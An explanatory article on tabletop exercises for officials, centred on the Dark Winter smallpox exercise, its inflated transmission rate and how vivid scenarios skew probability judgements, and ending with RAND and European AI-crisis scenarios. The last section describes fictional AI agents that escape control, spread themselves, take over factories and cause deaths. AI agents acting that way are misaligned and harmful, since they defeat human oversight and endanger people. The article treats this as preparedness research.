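# Tabletop exercises and scenario simulations for conveying AI threats to officials

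## What tabletop exercises are and why they are used to warn officials

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people in assigned roles respond to a fictional crisis, without moving real staff or equipment. Emergency managers, health departments and military planners have long used such exercises to rehearse for epidemics, attacks and other disasters. Since about 2018 researchers have also run them on crises caused by artificial intelligence (AI), often with serving or former officials as the players. The organisers want to rehearse a response and to make the threat seem real to the people who would have to deal with it.

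It is hard to warn officials by ordinary argument about a threat that has never materialised. Lakoff, in *Unprepared*, describes how American specialists in biological defence faced this problem in the late 1990s. They could only describe what would happen if someone released smallpox or anthrax, and their projections did not make officials feel the urgency that they felt themselves. Defence strategists were not used to thinking of disease as a weapon, and many doubted the danger of a mass attack that had no precedent and whose likelihood nobody could calculate. Planning for advanced AI runs into similar doubts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on AI exercises at the research organisation RAND, notes that experts did not even agree on what artificial general intelligence is (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can).

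A specialist who explains an attack in enough detail to convince a doubtful official may also help an attacker. A tabletop exercise avoids this problem, at least in part, because the players start after the fictional attack has happened and discuss what to do next.

### Drills, wargames and written scenarios

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) exercise manual, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), sets out a common vocabulary that separates discussion-based exercises from operational ones. Tabletop exercises are discussions, and the manual lists changing participants' perceptions among their possible aims, along with improving understanding and finding weaknesses. In a drill, by contrast, the staff of one agency perform one function and evaluators measure them against a standard. One of the manual's sample objectives is for city staff to send a public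 alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a chemical spill. A drill can test whether they meet that deadline, while a discussion can show whether they know whose job it is to send the alert.

A wargame, as the term is used here, has an opposing team that chooses its own moves. The course of events therefore depends on play, whereas the organisers of a tabletop exercise write most of it beforehand. RAND researchers considered both designs in the early 1990s while preparing exercises on the spread of nuclear weapons. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) explain in *"The Day After..." Study* that they decided against a two-sided game because each game might have developed differently, which would have kept them from comparing how different groups handled the same problem. Running the game would also have left the staff too busy to watch the players. A strategy game is similar to a wargame, but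 several teams with rival aims act over simulated years, and rules or a referee decide the results. People use these terms loosely, however, and RAND has called its own AI sessions both exercises and games.

A scenario is the fictional course of events that the players face. An author can also publish a scenario by itself, as a story or a report, but then nobody asks readers to decide whether to close an airport today or wait for better information, and nobody across the table objects to their answer. Lakoff gives a vivid example by the epidemiologist Donald Henderson, in which a germ released into the air goes unnoticed until patients with a strange disease turn up in emergency rooms days or weeks later. On Lakoff's account, this was among the projections that failed to move officials to act.

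### How a session runs

Sessions vary widely in size and length. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, describe 31 exercises they ran with state and local health departments in 13 US states between 2003 and 2006. The exercises lasted from two to eight hours and had between 5 and 44 participants.

Organisers first decide what they want to test or show, then write a scenario that raises it. They also assign roles. Health department staff generally play themselves, while a former deputy secretary may play a cabinet member in an exercise for senior officials. The political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield, who helped to run early games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), advised organisers to hide the problem from the players until play began, so that they would react as they would in a real crisis.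 In *Political Gaming*, Bloomfield (1959) also wanted each team to write down its goals and its reading of the situation before making a move, so that at the end it could compare these notes with what it had done.

The facilitator, who runs the session and often plays the national security adviser, opens by briefing the players on what has happened up to a given date, or has an expert do so. In the health department exercises, the briefing typically consisted of one or a few case reports from the start of an outbreak. The players then ask questions, argue about what the reports mean and settle on a response.

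During the exercise, the organisers give players injects, which are new pieces of information such as a memo, a briefing or a news clip. For one game at MIT, the staff wrote a newspaper every night, including columns in the style of famous commentators, and the players read each morning how the world had changed overnight. Injects can also steer the players. For exercises with real operations, FEMA's manual provides for spare injects that staff release when a key player has not taken an expected step. In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator can also steer players with a pointed question. Some of the facilitators in Dausey and colleagues' series only introduced the scenario and supplied updates, while others led the discussion throughout. If a group needed heavy prompting to reach a conclusion, the exercise is weaker evidence that officials would reach it unaided.

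Each turn consists of a briefing, a discussion and a decision. The scenario then moves forward by hours, days or weeks, usually to a worse situation, and the players get a new briefing.

When play stops, the participants hold a debrief, or "hot wash", to discuss what they did well and badly. The organisers then describe what the players did, and draw conclusions from it, in an after-action report. FEMA's manual pairs this report with an improvement plan, which lists corrective actions, the people responsible for them and a deadline. One such action might be to write a playbook, a response plan prepared before a crisis that sets out who does what.

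### Training staff, finding gaps and persuading officials

Whether an exercise succeeded depends on its purpose, and organisers often have more than one. They may want to train staff, find gaps in plans, or persuade people that a threat matters.

Training has succeeded if participants do their jobs better in a later exercise or a real emergency, so measuring its success requires a second test. Dausey and colleagues had the impression that health departments performed better towards the end of their series of exercises than at the beginning. But they never ran an exercise with the same department twice, and they had no experimental design. Health departments were also receiving federal money for preparedness in those years, so the exercises may have had little to do with the improvement.

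An exercise meant to find gaps succeeds if players discover a problem that was not apparent from their plans and would matter in a real emergency, and somebody then fixes it. Exercises seem to be good at finding such problems. In Dausey and colleagues' series, officials were often unsure who should collect laboratory samples from patients, and in a few places the police learned during the session that they were responsible for transporting the samples. One participant remarked that the department had pop-up tents and beds but no "pop-up people" to staff them. The series did not include repeat sessions to check whether anyone had fixed these problems, and Dausey and colleagues concluded that the field still needed reliable measures of performance.

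From the organisers' point of view, an exercise has persuaded an official who leaves taking the threat more seriously and acts on it by spending money, assigning staff or changing a law. A stricter standard would require the official's new view to be more accurate than the old one. Players' reactions cannot show whether it is, because a skilfully staged exercise about an impossible attack could frighten them as much as one about a likely attack. Evidence that the threat is real has to come from outside the exercise.

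These purposes also require different designs. An exercise meant to find gaps in a plan has to give the players some chance of success, because a crisis that no plan could contain reveals little about the one being tested. Organisers who want to persuade officials have a reason to make the players fail. They also want the most senior participants they can recruit, while training needs the staff who will do the work in an emergency.

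Bloomfield argued in his lecture that political games had succeeded most clearly in teaching, and that they had little or no educational value for experienced practitioners. That is awkward for anyone who wants to use them to warn senior people. But those practitioners were diplomats, officers and scholars of diplomacy, and the games were about diplomacy. An experienced official facing an unfamiliar technology is arguably closer to one of Bloomfield's students.

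### From RAND's political games to the "Day After" method

Games about politics, as distinct from battles, are older than the Cold War. According to Bloomfield, the German army's academy held large military and political games in the 1930s that included businessmen and politicians as players, and Japanese planners in the summer of 1941 used what they called "table-top maneuvers" to play through the coming attack on the United States. Today's exercises for officials, however, trace back to RAND, which in the 1950s worked mainly for the US Air Force.

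*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history based on RAND's archives, describes two rival "Cold War Games" built there in the mid-1950s. RAND's mathematicians wrote fixed rules with predictable consequences to keep the players' judgement out of the game. Its social scientists, among them Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, considered that judgement the point of the game. They gathered regional specialists into American, Soviet and Western European teams and let them try anything the referees found plausible. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controls, such as a famine, a technical breakthrough or the death of a leader, and these served as injects. The social scientists played their game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Three senior State Department diplomats joined the RAND staff for the last round, and the players spent nearly all their working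 time on it for a month.

The mathematicians' game ended in nuclear war several times. Once, the United States and the Soviet Union both opened with hydrogen bombs, and a fictional Middle Eastern power then occupied both countries. The social scientists' game never went nuclear. W. P. Davison later recalled that its players had "a sense of crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to choose. He added that they judged real foreign policy differently afterwards, though no one measured their opinions before and after. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the restraint to the game's realism, which engaged the players' emotions. This may well be right, but the two games also had different rules and players, and there were too few rounds to isolate the cause.

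In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) discuss the benefits of their game as education, testing strategies before they are used in real events, and finding research questions. Changing minds was at most a by-product at this stage.

Millot and colleagues developed the "Day After" method in a study that the Air Force commissioned when the end of the Cold War had unsettled American thinking about nuclear weapons. More than 200 people from government, Congress, the armed services, research institutes and the press took part. They worked in groups of 6 to 12 as advisers to a US president, and each of the three steps ended with a decision memo. The first step was "The Day Of", when the nuclear status quo changed, for example because central control over the Soviet arsenal broke down. Then came "The Day After", when someone had used a nuclear weapon. Finally, the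 organisers took the players back to "The Day Before", months or years earlier, and asked which policies adopted now would make the crisis less likely or less damaging.

The format is distinctive in reversing time, so players spend hours managing the consequences of not preventing a crisis before they discuss how to prevent it. Many participants in the 1993 study concluded that the United States should concentrate on stopping such scenarios from becoming possible, although the format required them to think about exactly that. Millot and colleagues said their findings carried no statistical weight, but they believed they had uncovered the main schools of thought in Washington.

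Two years later RAND applied the method to a threat that was technical as well as unprecedented. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports on an exercise about attacks through computer networks, which RAND ran six times between January and June 1995 with senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry. In the scenario, a conflict with Iran around the year 2000 reached into systems inside the United States. Molander and colleagues valued the method partly as a quick way to teach the basics to policymakers who did not know the subject. They also noticed that participants almost always came to see the problem as larger as they played, which is close to what an organiser hoping to warn officials would want. However, this was the impression of researchers who had themselves grown more worried as they worked on the subject, and they found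 no firm agreement among participants on how grave the threat was.

RAND's recent exercises on AI crises draw on the same method. Dark Winter, a 2001 smallpox exercise, kept much of the Cold War format but, as Lakoff points out, had no opposing team, so the players struggled only with the disease and their own government's weaknesses.

### What players need to know and what an attacker would need

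A president's adviser has to make decisions about money, alliances, public statements and orders to agencies, none of which requires knowing how to build the weapon in the scenario. An exercise can therefore describe the consequences of an attack and leave out operational detail, meaning information that would help someone carry it out. Operational detail is a common source of information hazard, the risk that spreading true information will cause harm.

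Suppose a museum holds an exercise for its trustees in which thieves have taken a painting at night and the alarm stayed silent for forty minutes. With that information, the trustees can work out who should call the police, what to tell the painting's owner and whether to open in the morning. The make of the alarm and the way to silence it are operational details that wouldn't help with any of these decisions but would be very useful to a thief.

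The same division applies to more serious subjects. An outbreak scenario can give the average number of people whom one infected person infects without explaining how anyone obtained or released the germ. An AI scenario can state that the attackers used an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, without describing what they had it do. FEMA's manual calls for the technical details needed to depict events accurately, but its examples are the date, the time and the damage. It also tells planners to consider who receives classified scenario material and to keep the type of threat out of press releases.

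Leaving out the method reduces the hazard but doesn't remove it, because even the fact that the museum's alarm can fail silently is of some use to a thief. Without the method, a sceptical trustee may also doubt that the alarm could fail that way. The facilitator can ask the trustees to accept it for the afternoon, but the doubt will remain. A security engineer could vouch for it, which would satisfy those who trust the engineer. Explaining the fault behind closed doors would probably convince everyone present, but they would then all know how to silence the alarm.

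## How Dark Winter's scenario was built

Dark Winter, held at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington on 22 and 23 June 2001, simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. Its organisers aimed it at the kind of senior official whom ordinary warnings about biological weapons had failed to move. The idea came from John Hamre, head of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The organisers' web page, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, lists the main designers as Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby, physicians at the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies, and Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier of the research company ANSER.

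The exercise's stated aim, which Lakoff quotes, was to make senior national security experts more aware of the biological threat and "to catalyze actions that would improve prevention and response strategies". A month after the exercise, Hamre gave a House subcommittee five narrower goals, listed in the hearing record, the House Committee on Government Reform's *Combating Terrorism* (2002). The organisers wanted to see how a biological attack would affect national security, how federal and state governments would deal with each other, how leaders would share out scarce vaccine, what they would tell the public, and what ethical problems they would face. Hamre also stressed that two non-profit foundations, not the government or a contractor, had paid for the exercise.

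A profile of O'Toole and her colleagues in Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine, describes Dark Winter more bluntly as "intended to shock influential people in Washington". O'Toole told the magazine that it had "succeeded magnificently". The designers therefore meant to persuade from the start, which matters when judging the numbers they chose.

### Former officials around the table

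Sam Nunn, who had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, played the president. David Gergen, a former presidential adviser, played the national security adviser. James Woolsey and William Sessions played the heads of the CIA and the FBI, their former jobs, and Frank Keating, the serving governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Journalists from NBC, CBS, the BBC and the *New York Times* questioned the president at a press conference.

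Lakoff gives two reasons for recruiting people of this rank. The players knew from experience how officials would react, and current officials were likely to believe their accounts of the exercise. But some players were close to the organisers. Nunn chaired the CSIS board of trustees, and Woolsey was a veteran of the institute.

The designers also played roles. O'Toole played the chair of the Deputies Committee, the group of second-ranking officials who prepare decisions for the National Security Council. Larsen played the deputy national security adviser, and Inglesby played an assistant to the health secretary. In these roles they could supply a fact or clear up a misunderstanding without interrupting the exercise. The players therefore got much of their medical advice, and nearly all their policy options, from the people who had written the scenario.

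Pitt Med describes the setting as a long table in the pit of an indoor amphitheatre, under stage lighting, with several dozen observers watching from the dark.

### Three meetings and four channels of information

The exercise consisted of three meetings of the National Security Council, set on 9, 15 and 22 December 2002. The players held the first on a Friday evening and the other two the next day, and finished with a 90-minute debrief.

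The players expected the first meeting to be about Iraq, whose troops had moved towards the Kuwaiti border. Gergen opened it by showing a local television report from Oklahoma City about a mysterious illness. Nunn then announced that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had confirmed smallpox there, and that someone had presumably released it on purpose, since the disease no longer existed in nature. The Gulf crisis stayed on the agenda throughout, so the players had to decide whether to send troops abroad while also looking for people to guard hospitals at home.

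A note at the front of *Dark Winter* (2001), the exercise script from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, lists four ways the organisers gave players information: briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips. Each meeting began with briefings on the state of the epidemic, and later briefings set out policy options. On the first evening, Inglesby used photographs of patients to explain what smallpox does to the body, and O'Toole showed maps of the known cases.

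Individual players received memos relevant to their own departments. The secretary of state received a list of other countries' vaccine stocks. The CIA director learned that villages around a suspected Iraqi laboratory had emptied. The attorney general got a summary of the law on quarantine, the domestic use of troops and martial rule. If a player didn't share a memo, the others lacked information they might need, as can easily happen in a real cabinet.

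Larsen read out the news summaries, which covered several days in a few headlines, at the start of the second and third meetings. Much of the news was about the government's failings. In one story, police in riot gear pushed back a mother begging for vaccine for her child. The organisers also showed five video clips, some in the middle of a discussion. In one, an expert on a cable news channel warned of "a very dark winter in America", which includes the exercise's title.

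The players needed the briefings and memos to make their decisions. The headlines and clips gave them less to act on, but showed them frightened families and a public losing confidence in its leaders.

### How the vaccine ran out

On 9 December there were 20 confirmed cases in Oklahoma City and 30 suspected ones across Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania. The United States had 12 million doses of vaccine, while the metropolitan areas of the three affected cities alone had about 11.3 million inhabitants. O'Toole, in her role, offered the council three plans:

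- Vaccinate only patients' contacts and essential workers likely to meet patients. This would leave 8.9 million doses.
- Vaccinate everyone in the three cities, and send 500,000 doses to any other state that reported cases. This would leave 6.1 million doses before any new state asked for its share.
- Vaccinate the three cities and send 125,000 doses to every state at once. This would leave 1.4 million doses.

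All three plans set aside 2.5 million doses for the armed forces. The players chose the approach that used the fewest doses, ring vaccination, which protects the people around each patient. They also held back some doses for emergency workers and new outbreaks.

By the second meeting, six days later in the story, only 1.25 million doses remained. The script accounts for the other 10.75 million. The armed forces and the National Guard had received 1.75 million. On 11 December, under growing political pressure, the government had released a million doses each to Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania, and by 14 December it had sent half a million to each of 12 affected states.

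Most of the stock therefore disappeared between meetings, when the players were not deciding anything. They had voted to ration the vaccine, but in the story political pressure then overrode the rationing. That is plausible, because a governor with riots outside the clinics would hardly have accepted a small allotment. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) say in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* that the organisers worked the players' decisions into the story as far as possible. Even so, the players never got to choose whether to give in to the pressure.

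In the scenario, Britain gave half a million more doses and Russia four million, and these were gone too by 22 December. The United States then had 16,000 cases in 25 states. A thousand people had died, 200 of them from the vaccine, and American manufacturers would not have new vaccine ready for at least four weeks.

### What the players argued about

The first dispute was over who should get the vaccine. Some players wanted to reserve doses for the military, while those representing the states argued that nurses, police and ambulance crews were the front line in this war. Nunn came to agree that nobody could expect these workers to go near patients without being vaccinated. He also had to choose between the doctors, who wanted to trace and treat patients, and the investigators, who wanted to find the attackers, and he gave priority to health.

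The sharpest quarrel began when the organisers announced that the governor of Texas had closed the border with Oklahoma and sent the Texas National Guard to enforce the closure. Nunn's security advisers urged him to take control of the Guard from the governor. Keating defended states' rights, and the attorney general replied that this question "got settled at Appomattox", where the main Confederate army surrendered in 1865. Nunn later told the House subcommittee that he refused to federalise the Guard because he feared the troops would disobey an order to stop protecting their own families. Instead, he kept sending Keating out of the room to negotiate with Texas.

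Keating had meanwhile closed Oklahoma's airports and roads to everything except essential supplies and personnel. When somebody asked what authority he had, he said he was the governor. He also recalled that the military's first response to the attack was to find out who did it and bomb them.

Once the vaccine had run out, the players had to discuss confining people by force. Nunn told the subcommittee that isolation was the only strategy left, "but you don't know who to isolate". In the last meeting, a defector blamed Iraq for the attack, and anonymous letters demanded that American forces leave the Gulf region. The council then had to consider how certain it needed to be before retaliating.

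Hamre testified that the group had expected to discuss the mechanics of government but ended up asking how to save democracy. None of these arguments depended on exactly how fast smallpox spreads, although the players might have argued less heatedly in a smaller epidemic.

### The model behind the numbers

The players never saw the assumptions that drove the epidemic. *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* (Barrett, 2006), an anthropologist's critique of the exercise, reports them from the account by O'Toole and colleagues. The attack infected 3,000 people in three shopping malls. The transmission rate was 10, meaning that each infected person infected 10 others on average. About 30% of patients died, and a fifth of the population still had some immunity from old vaccinations.

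To choose the rate, the designers looked at 34 smallpox outbreaks in Europe between 1958 and 1973, each started by a traveller who brought the disease into a country that had eliminated it. They used the 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia as their model.

That outbreak began with a man who returned to Kosovo from a pilgrimage to Mecca. According to Barrett, he infected 11 people without falling ill himself. Those 11 infected 142 more, or about 13 each. The outbreak caused 174 cases and 35 deaths, so only about 20 cases came later. By then the Yugoslav authorities had isolated suspected patients by force and were vaccinating the entire population of 21 million, using vaccine from abroad. The first two rounds of infection therefore fit a transmission rate of 10 or a little more, but in the next round the number of new cases fell by more than four fifths.

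In Dark Winter, the rate stayed at 10. At the last meeting, O'Toole showed a slide that projected the epidemic over four generations, 17 days apart. The sum behind it is simple:

- first generation, 17 December: 3,000 cases
- second generation, 3 January: 3,000 × 10 = 30,000
- third generation, 20 January: 30,000 × 10 = 300,000
- fourth generation, 6 February: 300,000 × 10 = 3,000,000

The slide showed 1 million deaths by the end. At 30% mortality, 900,000 people in the fourth generation would die, so the designers seem to have rounded the rate up to a third. O'Toole's notes for the slide describe the figures as "highly speculative".

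The projection assumes that nothing slows the disease between December and February. The designers had some grounds for this, because the vaccine had run out and the new supply would arrive only around the third generation or later. Barrett himself thinks Yugoslavia might have continued on a similar path without foreign help. But the constant rate excludes any effect from isolating the sick, which requires no vaccine, or from people staying at home to avoid infection, as shoppers in the scenario had already begun to do.

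The result is also very sensitive to the rate, because the calculation multiplies by it three times. At a rate of 3, the same 3,000 infections lead to 81,000 cases in the fourth generation instead of 3 million.

| Transmission rate | Second generation | Third generation | Fourth generation | Deaths in fourth generation at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 7,200 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 | 24,300 |
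| 6 | 18,000 | 108,000 | 648,000 | 194,400 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 | 900,000 |
| 13 | 39,000 | 507,000 | 6,591,000 | 1,977,300 |

The last row is included because O'Toole told the players on the first evening that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others. She added that low immunity, travel and city life would now help the disease spread. So the players heard a figure even higher than the one in the model, with no hint that specialists disagreed about it.

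### The dispute over the transmission rate

Many specialists thought 10 infections per patient was far too high. J. Michael Lane, who had directed the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, said in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that a patient had rarely infected more than two or three people. Patients become infectious only when symptoms appear, and by then they usually feel too ill to leave bed. Lane also called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate them effectively.

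Two estimates came out within months of the exercise, too late for the designers to use. Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001), in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, assumed a transmission rate of 3. They calculated that if 100 people were infected at the start, quarantine and vaccination together could stop the outbreak within a year, after about 4,200 cases. Gani and Leach (2001), in *Transmission Potential of Smallpox in Contemporary Populations*, put the rate between 3.5 and 6 for historical populations with almost no immunity.

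Later studies did not agree on how many people each smallpox case infects. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination*, a simulation study, treats two to five further infections per case as plausible for historical smallpox. The model in *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* uses 6.87, from an earlier estimate that ranged from 4.52 to 10.1. According to *Smallpox Models as Policy Tools*, part of the difficulty is that the people who collected the historical data were trying to stop the disease, not to provide data for models.

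Some of these figures also measure different things. Lane described outbreaks in which many people had been vaccinated and health workers responded quickly, whereas Gani and Leach estimated how smallpox spreads where hardly anyone is immune. Gani and Leach's situation is closer to the scenario, because most Americans in 2001 had no protection. Even so, 10 is well above the top of their range.

The designers could cite real outbreaks as bad as the one in their scenario. In 1970 a patient with a cough infected 19 people in a hospital in Meschede, Germany, including a man who had only walked into the lobby by mistake. On the first evening the players heard about a German hospital outbreak, probably this one, though they were told it had caused 30 infections. In Poland in 1963, 99 people besides the first patient fell ill before the authorities recognised the disease. Duffy, who retold the exercise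 for the magazine *Backwoods Home*, reports that the designers considered a transmission rate of 10 conservative. Lakoff says instead that they chose Yugoslavia's rate because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely.

The history of such outbreaks supports Lakoff's view that the choice was not typical. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a review of 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War, reports that the first patient in each infected a median of 2 people, with a range of 0 to 38. A rate of 10 is therefore possible for one traveller who coughs in a crowded hospital. It is harder to defend as an average for 3,000 people infected at once, since most of them would presumably infect few others and bring the average down. But 3,000 simultaneous cases would also have overwhelmed the teams who trace patients' contacts, a problem no European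 country had to face. A rate somewhat above the historical norm therefore seems reasonable for the first weeks, but 10 seems too high to apply to every generation of cases.

The shortage of vaccine does not depend on this dispute. Meltzer and colleagues found that health workers had given a median of 2,155 doses per case to stop past outbreaks. At that ratio, 12 million doses would be enough for about 5,600 cases. Dark Winter began with 3,000, and even if each case had infected only three other people, the total would have reached 12,000 by the second generation. This is only a rough guide, because the ratio comes mostly from much smaller outbreaks. But it suggests that the designers could have used a far lower transmission rate and still shown that the country had too little vaccine for an attack of this size, though they could not have projected a million deaths.

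### Whether the players could have succeeded

Lakoff goes further than the critics of the transmission rate and argues that no decision available to the players could have averted disaster. The size of the attack, the transmission rate and the vaccine stock settled the outcome before the exercise began. The scenario also ended before new vaccine arrived, so the players had no chance to recover. When Christopher Shays, who chaired the House hearing, asked his staff how the players had got the epidemic under control, they told him that the players had not.

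The criticism returned in 2009, when President Obama nominated O'Toole to run the science directorate of the Department of Homeland Security. Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist, told Fox News (2009) that Dark Winter had tripled the normal transmission rate and so guaranteed a "disastrous outcome". At the confirmation hearing, Senator Carl Levin said that critics had raised questions about O'Toole's past writings. He asked permission to send these critics written questions and to let O'Toole respond to their answers. Levin's opening statement, printed in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Nominations of Hon. Tara J. O'Toole and Jeffrey D. Zients* (2011), does not mention Dark Winter, though some accounts treat his remarks as an attack on the exercise.

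The organisers say they were looking for weaknesses, not making a forecast. Larsen says in Offgrid's *Operation Dark Winter* that the aim was to find out how well prepared the country was. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security now states on its page that the model's inputs were fictional. Margaret Hamburg, who played the health secretary, called the exercise "a simulation of a worst-case scenario" in testimony to a Senate committee at the time.

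Treating Dark Winter as a stress test rather than a forecast is a good defence of part of what it found. Engineers can find where a bridge will crack by putting more weight on it than it normally carries. The exercise similarly showed that the country had too little vaccine, that hospitals had no spare capacity, and that a president and a governor could disagree about who commanded the National Guard. These problems would have been real in a smaller epidemic too.

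The defence is weaker where the organisers wanted to test decisions. Hamre told Congress that there were no right or wrong answers, which means that nobody could learn which vaccination plan works best. Dark Winter ran once, with one set of players. The organisers could have run the scenario again with another group, as RAND did in its "Day After" exercises, or with a transmission rate of 3, and compared the results.

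Barrett mainly criticizes the designers for what they left out when they borrowed from Yugoslavia. About 71% of the patients there lived in Kosovo, a poor province whose Albanian majority distrusted the government. Ring vaccination failed partly because people would not tell soldiers whom they had met, and few of the soldiers spoke Albanian. Barrett argues that the players needed to hear this to learn that a country cannot build trust or local clinics in the middle of an epidemic. He somewhat overstates how little the exercise dealt with such problems. By the second meeting, contacts of patients were ignoring requests to stay at home, and rumours were circulating that the government was saving the good vaccine for the elite. But the players only heard about these problems in a briefing. In the model, as Barrett points out, every infected person was equally likely to infect anyone else, and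 distrust had no effect on how well vaccination worked.

### How vivid scenarios affect judged probability

A worst-case scenario can help people find gaps but also mislead them about how likely it is. Donald Henderson, who founded the Johns Hopkins centre, had said at a meeting in 1999 that an attack was unlikely but would have catastrophic consequences. The players in the exercise spent two days dealing with those consequences, but were given no way to estimate how likely an attack was.

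Psychologists have found that imagining an event can make people think it more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked people to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one than those who imagined a Ford victory, though they had learned nothing new about the election. Carroll proposed that imagining an event makes it come to mind more easily, and that people judge events that come to mind easily to be more likely.

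Adding detail can have a similar effect, as Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the next year. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second event is only one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the second group's average estimate was 3.1%, while the first group's was 2.2%.

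Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would follow. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made the story easier to believe even though it required another event.

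Dark Winter's scenario gave the attack a motive in the Gulf crisis, a possible supplier in the former Soviet weapons programme, and victims in three named cities during the Christmas shopping season. Each detail made the attack easier to picture but that exact sequence of events less likely. Video clips and photographs of patients presumably made the attack even easier to picture. Hamburg told the House subcommittee that the exercise had made the prospect of an attack "vivid for all who participated", and O'Toole considers vividly imagining an attack the first step in preparing for one.

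An official who left Andrews Air Force Base thinking a smallpox attack was more likely than they had previously believed may therefore have been responding to the story, since the exercise contained little evidence about the likelihood of an attack. Expertise offers only limited protection against this effect, judging by the forecasters in Istanbul. But the experiments do not show how large the effect was in Dark Winter. Carroll's participants spent a short time imagining an election, while Nunn and his colleagues spent two days in their roles and had years of experience with intelligence reports. A good story also did not convince the forecasters that the event would happen, since even their higher estimate was below half of one per cent.

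The exercise may also have made some players' judgements more accurate. If they had dismissed biological attacks because they had never pictured one, their earlier estimates may have been too low, and a vivid story could have moved them in the right direction. Asking players for a probability before and after the exercise would have shown how far their estimates moved, but not whether the new ones were more accurate.

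## How much technical detail the scenarios contain

The Dark Winter players learned a great deal about smallpox patients and vaccine stocks, but very little about how anyone could have obtained the virus or released it in three shopping malls. Later exercises, including those about AI, have mostly been similar, with much more detail about the consequences of a threat than about the technical steps that would cause them.

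The information in a threat scenario falls into four kinds:

- Consequences are what happens to people, services and the economy, such as deaths, power cuts and shortages.
- The capability is what the designers assume an attacker or a technology can do, for example that an AI model can help to design a virus.
- The actor is whoever caused the crisis, along with any motive.
- The method is how they did it, including the materials, tools and steps. Most operational detail is of this kind.

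These categories overlap. The date and place of an attack are part of the method, but doctors need them to find the people who were exposed. A capability also becomes a method if the designers describe it in enough detail.

### What five scenarios gave the players

Clade X, a 2018 pandemic exercise with prominent former officials as players, used an invented disease. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2018) describes it as a moderately contagious and moderately lethal new strain that combined elements of two known viruses. In the scenario, the people behind the disease wanted to reduce the world's population to pre-industrial levels, according to Indiana Public Media's *The Lessons Of A Pandemic Simulation* (2019). Pandora Report's *Clade X Discussion Panel* (2019) records that one of the exercise's designers said at a later panel that about 10% of patients died and no countermeasure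 existed, but a laboratory test was ready by the time the fictional council met.

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, which Smith and colleagues ran four times in 2025, is about a cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls. RAND's Viral Uplift scenario is about an AI-generated virus released by accident. *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a third scenario, about FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a government-backed developer. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played it as cabinet members.

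The table compares what the organisers gave players. Its last column lists the parts of the method that published accounts leave out. In the RAND sessions, an expert may have given players more detail if asked.

| Scenario | Consequences | Capability assumed | Actor | Method left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter | Cases, deaths, vaccine stocks, incubation time, photographs of patients | Attackers can grow and spread smallpox | Unknown at first, later a suspected state sponsor | How they obtained, produced and released the virus |
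| Clade X | Outbreaks in Germany and Venezuela, 10% mortality, no countermeasure | A private group can engineer a new virus | A group that wants far fewer people on Earth | Design, production and release of the virus |
| Viral Uplift | A global pandemic | AI models can generate new biological threats | An accidental release, then states and other groups seeking similar weapons | Use of the AI models, laboratory work |
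| Robot Insurgency | 26 dead in Los Angeles, disrupted vehicles, water and power | AI agents can spread by themselves and take over factories | Withheld in the first turn, then uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive | The flaws that the agents exploited, how they spread |
| FlowGPT | Cyberattacks that may amount to a national crisis | Criminals can exploit an advanced model at scale, and later an equally capable open-weight one | Criminals | Attack techniques, use of the model |

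All five scenarios described the consequences in some detail and presented the AI capability as a fact of the story. They differed most in what they told players about who was responsible. The organisers of Robot Insurgency deliberately withheld this, and Smith and colleagues found that players' choices depended on it more than on almost anything else. Players regarded an attack by China as an act of war, but they wanted China's help to contain an AI agent that had escaped control. They could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it.

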